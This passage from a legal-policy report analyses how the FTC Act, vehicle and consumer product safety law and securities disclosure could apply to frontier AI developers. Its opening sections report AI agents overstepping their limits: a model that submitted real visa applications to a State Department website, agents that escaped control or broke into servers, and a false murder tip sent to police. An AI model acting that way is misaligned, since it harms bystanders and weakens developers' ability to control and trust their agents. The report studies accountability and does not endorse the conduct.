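Other incidents did less damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. OpenAI's models also visited the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but OpenAI said they read only public information.

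The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the inquiry began in the summer, and The Indian Express reports that the first steps came before OpenAI's July disclosure. The legal theory is that the companies may have used unfair or deceptive practices, including by exposing consumers to agents that escape control.

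The inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit research group that both companies used to analyze incidents involving their agents. Section 5 mostly applies to businesses run for profit, so METR is probably more useful to the FTC as a source of evidence than as a defendant. The FTC could check a developer's account of an incident against METR's findings.

On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC used demands of more than 50 pages each to ask for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it sent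 similar demands to people at other AI companies. By early November it had not announced a case against anyone.

Under *Morton Salt*, these demands are the part of the investigation least open to legal challenge. A senior FTC official presented the inquiry's aims as modest, saying that the United States had to win the race to build the technology and that the FTC was not telling the companies to stop, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*.

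Any lawsuit would need the support of the commission, which has five seats but only two members, both Republicans, because President Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that Trump has nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, for a third seat.

### Ferguson's view of agents as tools

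The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to "anthropomorphizing" AI systems. He said in September that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own.

Both this and the finding that OpenAI lost control of its agents could be true, though they seem to conflict. An agent told to complete a task may break into a server to do so, even though nobody chose that method. The FTC could describe the developer's conduct as either using a tool that caused harm or failing to contain one. Unfairness does not require intent, so the agency would not have to decide what the agent was "really" doing.

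The tool comparison is less helpful to the FTC once a model is on sale. In the incidents that prompted the investigation, the developer was also the user, so nobody else could be blamed. If a customer tells a model to help design a weapon, the customer would be the first to blame under Ferguson's reasoning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has placed responsibility more directly on developers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

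### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on October 4, and Ferguson is one of its other leaders. Its name follows a September order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on the government's role in overseeing it. It is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force's review of how the government responds to AI failures includes powers that agencies already have.

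In October the Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Clayton later said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests the October instruction was not a binding rule.

The Force took a softer line in November. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a White House meeting at which officials asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that companies would report more of them. Ferguson attended. The request cannot change Section 5, but the FTC can choose not to sue. If it holds back because of the request, a court should not later treat that restraint as evidence that the FTC lacks authority.

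The Justice Department formed its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The National Law Review reports that the task force's founding memorandum, dated October 13, also called for guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programs. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that guidance on December 3.

*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page document under which companies should be able to explain to prosecutors what their AI systems may do, how they track risks and how managers learn of incidents. Merely instructing a system to follow the law does not prove that a compliance program works. But a program may earn credit even if it failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company found the problem early and reported it.

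The department wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance creates no new legal obligations. The disclaimer is narrow, because the department also maintained that existing criminal law covers AI as it does any other product. Proving intent is a larger obstacle for prosecutors. An AI system's unplanned behavior does not by itself create criminal liability, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. Section 5 is therefore better suited than criminal law to a developer that was merely careless.

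### An agent that breaks into another company

A developer might test an agent's hacking skills on a network that it knows has an open internet connection. If the agent gets out, breaks into another company's servers and copies files belonging to that company's users, the unfair practice in the FTC's view would be running the test with the connection open.

The FTC must first identify injured consumers. The hacked company is a business that may never have bought anything from the developer. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers when sellers cheat them, but a bystander fits that category less naturally. The company's users are a better choice. Section 45(n) requires injury to "consumers" but doesn't say that they must be the developer's customers. Some incidents have no obvious consumer victim, such as the visa applications that went to the State Department and the false murder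 tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

The injury must also be substantial. Stolen payment details or the cost of restoring lost work would count if enough people were affected. Copied files that nobody misused would raise the dispute in *LabMD* over whether exposure is an injury by itself. If no files were taken, the FTC would have to show that injury was likely, and the judge in *D-Link* rejected a claim based on risk alone. Evidence that an agent had already escaped a test network would help the FTC, much as the second break-in counted against Wyndham, because the developer could hardly argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

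Whether consumers could reasonably avoid the injury depends on whom the FTC names as the victims. If it names the hacked company, the developer can argue that the company should have fixed its own security. The developer cannot say the same of the users, who did not know about the test and could not repair the servers. Naming the users as the victims strengthens the FTC's case on two parts of the unfairness test.

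The developer's best defense may be that testing for hacking skills protects the public by revealing dangers before release. That is true, but the FTC has to weigh only what the developer and the public gained from leaving the connection open, not the value of all safety testing or of AI. That gain might be a few days of work saved. The developer would have a much stronger case if closing the connection would have made the test useless.

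The FTC could probably win a case like this one if it could prove real harm to users. It would be applying its data security theory to a company that caused a break-in instead of one that suffered it.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

Suppose a model might help someone release a deadly virus, but nobody has yet used it that way. Mass death is a substantial injury that the public could not reasonably avoid, so two parts of the test would be easy to meet. The dispute would be about whether the injury is "likely" and whether the model's benefits outweigh it.

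The FTC's best precedent is *International Harvester* (1984), which it later cited against LabMD. The company's gasoline tractors could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank, and the fuel could catch fire. The FTC held that the company's failure to warn owners adequately was unfair, since a warning cost little compared with the injuries it could prevent. The FTC issued no order because the company had by then run its own warning program.

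The decision appears to give only limited support for action against small risks of terrible injury, because somebody was almost certain to be hurt in that case, even though each owner faced a tiny risk. At a risk of one in 100,000, the upper limit in that case, a million tractors would injure about ten people on average, and the chance of no injuries would be less than one in 20,000.

A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths would cause an average of 1,000 deaths, a hundred times the number of people injured in the tractor example. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies. A court that considered the expected harm would find the model far worse than the tractors, while a court that asked whether injury will probably occur would find it likely from the tractors but unlikely from the model. The Eleventh Circuit leaned toward the second approach in its preliminary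 *LabMD* ruling.

A court that accepted the first approach would still have to decide whose estimate of the probability to accept. Suppose that fixing the model would take three months, cost the developer and its customers $2 billion and eliminate the danger. The table values each life at $10 million to keep the numbers round.

| Chance of a million deaths | Average deaths | Value of preventing them | Compared with the $2 billion cost |
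|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $10 million | Far below |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | $2 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | Five times as high |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $100 billion | Fifty times as high |

The result depends on whether the chance is above or below one in 5,000, and the FTC can't determine that from past disasters. In the tractor case, it could count accidents. Here its experts would have to estimate how often the model gives useful help, how many people would try to misuse it and how many of them could carry out the remaining steps. The developer's experts could dispute each estimate. If all three were ten times too high, the overall probability would be 1,000 times too high.

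The developer could also dispute how much the fix would help. If the fix only halves the danger, the break-even probability doubles to one in 2,500. The developer might add that a rival will soon release an equally capable model, so delay would save fewer lives, or that the model will speed up medical research. A judge could easily decide that the harm in this calculation is one of the speculative harms that the FTC's 1980 letter ruled out.

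Developers' own warnings would help the FTC somewhat, because a company that has warned of a danger cannot easily dismiss it as fanciful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". But a general warning about AI does not show that a particular model has a particular dangerous fault, or how probable the harm is.

The FTC would do better to build a case on a smaller injury with the same cause. If an agent has already escaped and harmed people, the agency can seek an order requiring the developer to fix the weakness that let it escape. That fix might also prevent a much worse escape, and the FTC would not have to estimate the odds of one. This approach is weakest against a biological attack, which may not be preceded by smaller incidents.

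### Safety promises as a basis for deception

In a deception case, the FTC has to prove that a statement was misleading, rather than that an injury occurred or was likely, as its partial success against D-Link showed.

Frontier developers describe their safeguards in documents such as the plans that SB 53 requires, marketing materials and reports on new models. If a developer says it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release but skips the tests for one, the FTC can compare the statement with the company's records. In October, the FTC demanded both marketing materials and documents on safeguards, which it would need for that comparison.

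The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added a common set of promises. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump on September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments. Each company would:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
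- give an internal team the job of checking those controls and fixing problems;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism. The signatories could still face a deception claim, because such a claim depends on what consumers would understand, not on whether the promise is enforceable as a contract. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* is also addressed partly to consumers. The steps are meant to give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", and the signatories wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this".

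The wording still leaves a developer with good defenses. "Robust" controls can mean many things, and one escape does not prove that a company lacked them. A promise about future conduct is also not false merely because the company later breaks it. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept implying that it was complying after it knew otherwise. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A hospital buying an AI system might well care about outside audits, but someone using a free chatbot to plan a holiday might never have heard of the Accord.

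Later commitments are easier to check. In early December the White House announced that the companies would set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that the board committees would meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). If a company told customers in February that an independent auditor was checking its safeguards but had not hired one, the FTC would have a simple case.

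A deception case can make a company honest without making its model safe, because a developer can avoid deceiving anyone by promising less or by announcing that it is dropping a safeguard. State disclosure laws only slightly limit a developer's ability to promise less.

### Teachout's case for ordinary law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues that the country should rely on laws like these and strengthen them. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she objects to developers' requests for a special AI regulator, preemption of state laws and an antitrust exemption. In her view, companies that warn of catastrophe are announcing that they may build illegally dangerous products, which the law already has ways to deal with.

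Teachout mainly argues that liability works before anyone is hurt, because investors avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits, so companies do not build them. Lawsuits also bring out information. After patients sued over inadequate warnings, drug companies disclosed risks that regulators had missed, and product cases against carmakers led to specific safety rules. Teachout wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, because an industry can capture one federal agency more easily than all of them.

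The threat of a lawsuit can deter companies from creating ordinary dangers, as Teachout argues in response to the usual objection that enforcement comes after harm. It is a weaker deterrent for the worst dangers. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. A developer may also take a risk because it expects a rival to take the same one.

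Section 5 of the FTC Act is a poor example of the deterrence Teachout describes, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. She could fairly reply that this is a reason to strengthen the law, and she does call for stronger private rights to sue and better whistleblower laws.

Critics can also argue that courts and consumer agencies cannot set technical standards. A judge can decide whether a developer ignored a known gap, but is poorly equipped to decide which tests a model should pass before anyone knows how it might fail. The FTC could borrow standards from elsewhere, such as the Accord, whose controls the Justice Department has already cited in its guidance. But the Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies would be writing the rules by which the government judged them. Crowell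 & Moring notes that such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Teachout wants new safety laws added to existing law, and opposes trading existing law for them. Her argument is strongest against a bargain in which developers accept a weak federal regulator in return for protection from everyone else. It is less useful to officials who cite existing law as a reason to pass nothing new.

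### The proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC has also tried to use Section 5 against state AI laws. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement in response to Executive Order 14365, which directed the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception conflicts with state laws that require developers to alter a model's truthful output.

The preemption theory holds that a state law aimed at discrimination, such as Colorado's AI Act, may push a developer to change accurate answers. Because users expect a model to give the most accurate answer it can, the developer would then be deceiving them, which federal law forbids. Where a company cannot obey both laws, the state law gives way.

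The second and third steps are doubtful. Reducing discrimination often means removing an error or a factor that should not affect a decision, which does not make a system less truthful. Even where an answer does change, the developer can disclose the adjustment to users. Deception requires that a reasonable consumer be misled, so disclosure would normally let the developer comply with both laws.

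The Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law is broader than necessary. A federal statute can displace a conflicting state law without naming it, but a court, not the FTC, decides whether the two conflict. Section 5 has also coexisted for decades with state consumer protection laws that often go further. The FTC would have to explain why Congress's silence now displaces a state's rules on discrimination, a power the FTC did not claim when it wrote to Congress about unfairness in 1980.

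The statement is still a proposal. If the FTC adopted it, companies would know how the agency reads the law and might be more willing to challenge state rules.

Ferguson doubts that new federal rules are needed. He said in early September that there were already plenty of laws, and he has warned that large companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he questions the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

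Reading Section 5 broadly does not strictly contradict opposing new rules, since a regulator can believe that an existing law covers a problem and that another law would do more harm than good. The FTC took a similar but more careful position on personalized pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set what each customer pays. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency said Congress had not empowered it to ban the practice outright, but that it could still act against deceptive or unfair versions.

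The accuracy statement is harder to reconcile with the FTC's other positions. To displace a state law, Section 5 must impose a fairly definite duty that the state law would make a company break. But in its investigation of developers, the agency applies a general standard case by case, and it has set no rule on what a safe or accurate model must do. A court may question whether such an open-ended standard can conflict with a state's more specific one.

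The theory could also hurt the companies it is meant to protect. If users are entitled to expect accurate answers, a developer whose model often invents facts may be deceiving them, even if no state law is involved. A later FTC could quote the statement in a case against that developer.

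## Product-safety law: driver-assistance software and AI models

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act is the clearest example of an old safety law that now covers AI. Congress passed it in 1966, when cars had no computers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, now uses it to oversee software that steers and brakes cars.

NHTSA can order a recall when a vehicle or a piece of "motor vehicle equipment" has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Equipment includes any "system, part, or component" of a vehicle, as well as replacement parts and accessories. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30102. Definitions*, a defect can be in a vehicle's "performance" as well as in its construction, components or materials. That helps NHTSA address software defects, because software can behave dangerously even if no part breaks.

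In a bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software, including updates that owners install later, is motor vehicle equipment. When some commenters questioned this, NHTSA replied that the Act clearly covers all forms of equipment, and that the agency could order a recall even where no safety standard existed for the technology.

The bulletin has no legal force, but it relies on court rulings about mechanical parts. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that failures caused by an owner's foreseeable misuse can count as defects. NHTSA inferred that a driving system may be unsafe if it lets drivers hand over control but doesn't adequately account for their inattention. In a 1977 case about carburetors that caused engine fires, the same court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries could be unreasonable. That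 standard makes rare dangers easier to regulate than under the FTC Act, which requires an injury to be at least likely.

NHTSA's reading is persuasive because "system" is a natural word for software that controls a car's brakes. The agency was also applying a familiar power, the recall, to something new.

### Crash reports and the Autopilot recall

The Act also lets NHTSA require any person to file reports, much as the FTC could in *Morton Salt*. In 2021 it used this power to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving or "Level 2" driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention.

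NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a serious crash if its driver-assistance software was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

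These reports helped NHTSA investigate Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault or the data were too thin. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
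- In 145, it left a slippery road.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had turned off automatic steering without meaning to.

NHTSA learned of only 12 of the 467 crashes from owners' complaints, and of 421 from reports filed under the order or from the media. Without mandatory reporting, the agency might have missed most of these crashes.

The investigators concluded that drivers trusted Autopilot too much and that its controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. They did not identify a broken part. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

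Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on December 12, 2023. It made clear that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). Because Tesla chose to recall the cars, no court had to decide whether software that tempts drivers to stop paying attention is defective under the Act.

### How well the fix worked

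Tesla delivered the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a dealer. By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

The update made the warnings larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads. It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an option to turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever. With that setting, accidentally overriding the steering also turned off the cruise control, and the car slowed noticeably.

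Within months, NHTSA doubted that the update was enough. In April 2024 it opened a new investigation after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). These crashes fell into the same three groups as the earlier ones. Drivers of recalled cars also had to turn on the single-pull setting themselves and could turn it off again. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) adds that agency testers found no difference in when the warnings began if they covered the camera that watches the driver.

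Twenty crashes are weak evidence that the update failed without data on how far the cars had driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the fix. The warning test is better evidence, though it applies only when something blocks the camera. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher, telling Transport Topics (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

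### Vehicle oversight in 2026

NHTSA's oversight of driving software was active in 2026 but slow. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires an attentive driver. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or dust had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact.

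The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and was still asking for documents that July. Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars' driving systems in 2021, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

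A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). In April 2026, after software updates, NHTSA closed another inquiry, into a feature that lets users move parked Teslas by phone. The agency had found about 100 crashes but no injuries (Insurance Journal, 2026, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*).

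Tesla's software fixes have raised doubts, and so has one by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing Waymo's recall over violations involving school buses. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing its fix.

The public cannot fully check this work because companies may ask NHTSA to keep their written accounts of crashes confidential. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much people can learn from the redacted records.

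The Act also has carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA can check the vehicles afterward, but the Act does not make it a licensing agency. In September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service on its own certification. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

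In May 2026 NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order and announced plans to turn it into a rule. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that it chose not to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. That is reasonable for cars, which crash often enough to reveal a pattern, but a similar order for frontier AI would have to cover near misses.

The vehicle Act can apply to a frontier model only where the model helps operate a vehicle. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 is the main federal safety law for most other things people buy.

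### What the Consumer Product Safety Act covers

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment". The second part covers things people use without buying them, so a company could not avoid the Act by giving its product away. The definition mentions homes, schools and recreation but adds "or otherwise", so the place of use hardly matters.

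The Act leaves out articles that companies do not customarily make for consumers to buy or use. It also excludes whole classes of goods, most of which have their own laws. The U.S. Code's *§ 2052. Definitions* lists tobacco, motor vehicles and their equipment, and pesticides among them. It also excludes guns, aircraft, boats, food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, with some qualifications. Software is not on the list, but that alone does not make it an "article".

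If a product is covered, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has four main powers:

- **Reports.** A company must tell the CPSC immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.
- **Standards.** The CPSC can set requirements for a product's performance or warnings, and can ban a product if no feasible standard would protect the public. It must weigh costs against benefits. It must also rely on a voluntary industry standard if that standard is adequate and most companies are likely to follow it.
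- **Recalls.** After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to warn the public and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price.
- **Imminent hazards.** The CPSC can ask a federal court to act against a product that poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury, even if no safety standard applies.

The power over imminent hazards resembles the emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act, except that a judge would make the decision. The product-safety statute also protects bystanders, since a substantial hazard is one that endangers "the public". A model that helped someone release a virus could therefore count as a substantial hazard even if the victims had never used the model. But the statute covers only death, injury and illness, so it would not apply to a cyberattack that only stole money.

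The CPSC would also have to show a defect. Under its regulations, a kitchen knife is not defective for being sharp, because it has to be sharp to cut food. A developer could make the same argument about a model's knowledge of biology. The CPSC would have a stronger case if the developer had promised or tried to block dangerous answers and the safeguard failed.

### A toy, an app and a programming interface

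A toy containing a language model is plainly an article that consumers use. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told the group's testers where to find knives and matches. If such answers create a substantial risk of injury, the CPSC can seek a recall of the toy, whether the fault is in its software or its physical parts. The federal toy standard would help less, because it deals with hazards such as small parts and flammable materials. The CPSC would also find it hard to act against sexual or manipulative conversation unless it led to physical harm or illness.

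It is less clear whether the CPSC could act against the company that supplied the model. If the model runs on a chip inside the toy, it is arguably a component part. If it runs in a data center, the toy maker is buying a service, and the supplier could deny that it made any part of the toy.

A chatbot app easily meets the consumer-use requirement, since millions of people use them at home. The dispute is over whether an app is an article. The CPSC might call it a component of the phone, but the phone maker usually neither makes nor sells it. The vehicle Act deals with this problem by expressly covering accessories and additions, but the 1972 Act has no similar wording for things people add to a phone.

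The Act is hardest to apply to a frontier model that customers can reach only through a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and never delivers a copy. Because its customers are mostly businesses, the developer could also rely on the exclusion for articles not customarily made for consumers. The CPSC could respond that consumers use the model indirectly, through products those businesses build. That argument would be stronger if the same model also powered the developer's own chatbot. A model used only by the developer's staff would almost certainly be outside the Act, however dangerous it was.

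### Whether software is an "article"

The best argument for covering software is that a product's form often has little to do with its danger. If a gas oven comes with an app that can turn it on while nobody is home, the CPSC can treat the fault as a defect in the oven. It would be odd if the agency lost that power because another company sold the app separately. The Act also uses the broad word "article" to cover products that Congress could not have listed in 1972.

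Tesla's recall shows that a developer can "repair" software by updating it, so the 1972 Act's remedies can work in practice for software even though they seem designed for physical goods. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model faster than a shop can remove a product from its shelves.

The text still favors the view that software is not an "article," because in ordinary speech the word usually means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a trade law on imported "articles" covers only material things. The case involved digital models of teeth that a company had sent from Pakistan to the United States, where it used them to make dental aligners. One judge dissented, arguing that the law should adapt to new forms of trade. The ruling concerned a different statute and does not bind most courts, but a developer would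 cite it.

The CPSC's case is also weaker because it seems never to have recalled a program sold on its own, although consumers have bought software since the late 1970s. By regulating such programs, the agency would claim authority over every app that might injure someone, which could trigger the major questions doctrine. A court would therefore probably uphold action against the toy and reject action against the model behind the programming interface. It would more likely than not reject a case against the app.

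The CPSC has not clearly taken a position. A 2021 staff report, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, proposed a way to evaluate AI in consumer products but did not settle whether AI can be a product by itself. The commissioners neither reviewed nor accepted the report. When asked in January 2024 about applying a 1972 law to AI, then-chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric replied that the agency was doing "a lot of good work with the statute we have", according to ETCentric's *CES* (2024). His reply neither claimed authority over chatbots nor disclaimed it in a way that a developer could use against the agency.

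The CPSC was also in a weak position to test a new theory. President Trump removed three commissioners, including Hoehn-Saric, in May 2025. The law blog Retail Consumer Products Law reports that in August the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, set out plans for operating without a quorum (the minimum number of members needed to make formal decisions). A company could challenge any new rule issued without a quorum.

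The CPSC's recent work on AI has mostly been about its own use of the technology. A staff strategy describes Microsoft's Copilot assistant and models that classify products. AI and expanded data also featured heavily in a November 18, 2026 hearing on the agency's priorities, according to Product Safety Letter (2026).

### An AI app in a liability suit

Courts have been more willing to treat software as a product when an injured person sues. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer and Google, alleging, among other things, that the app did not properly check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

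In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), District Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expression in it. The claim about the missing age check concerns the app's design, but a claim that a character expressed a harmful idea might not.

This distinction between information and design faults would be hard to apply to a frontier model that gives someone instructions for a weapon. The developer would call the instructions information, while the victims would blame a faulty safeguard. The two overlap in Garcia's own claims, where the alleged design faults mattered because of the conversations they allowed.

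The ruling does not settle what the CPSC can do. Conway was applying Florida liability law. Judges develop that law case by case, and they can extend the word "product" to something new when the reasons for liability apply to it. A court deciding the CPSC's power would instead have to interpret the word "article" in a federal statute. A judge could sensibly hold the maker of an app liable for a death and still find that the CPSC cannot recall the app.

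*Garcia* is also a limited precedent. It is an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume the allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Europe's answer

The European Union dealt with the same uncertainty by changing the text. Its 1985 directive on product liability defined products as movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether software counted. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines products to include software, and its preamble says this covers AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

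Under the directive, the toy, the chatbot app and the model behind the programming interface could all be products. The company that supplied the toy's model could be liable as the maker of a defective component. A developer can also remain liable for faults it introduces in a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Its preamble does not treat information as a product, so European courts may face a dispute like the one in *Garcia*. Victims must still show a defect and its link to their injury, although courts can presume either in some technically complex cases. Only individuals can claim compensation, and the harms covered include death, injury, medically recognized psychological damage, and loss of personal property or data.

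The directive also gives no regulator the power to stop a model. It lets injured people seek compensation, and other EU laws determine what officials may do before anyone is hurt. Congress could give the CPSC that kind of power over software by adding "software" to the 1972 Act's definition. The CPSC would still have to prove that a particular model was defective, and its staff knows far more about products like cribs and heaters than about language models.

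## Securities law: Anthropic's share prospectus and the duty to disclose

Product-safety law may not cover a model that customers use only through a programming interface, but securities law applies to the developer as soon as it offers shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then regulates what the company tells investors. It does not judge whether the company's products are safe or its shares are worth buying.

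Congress chose this approach in the Securities Act of 1933. Many states already practiced "merit review", in which an official could forbid share sales that seemed unfair or unsound. Some continued for decades. In 1980, Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's first public shares to individual investors in the state because it considered them too risky. A 1996 federal law ended merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

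Under the 1933 Act, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, the document that investors receive. The prospectus must include a section on "risk factors", the material facts that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

### What Anthropic told investors

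Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement for its initial public offering. It published the filing on October 26. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops frontier AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages, about 15%, to risk factors in the filing for its own offering earlier in the year.

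The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of the company's candor. An extra warning is easy to add and may defeat a later lawsuit, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

Some of Anthropic's warnings have few precedents, though. The best-known is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the full sentence, in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), people inside and outside the company have raised this concern about AI built or run without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards are "incomplete", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone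 develop chemical or biological weapons.

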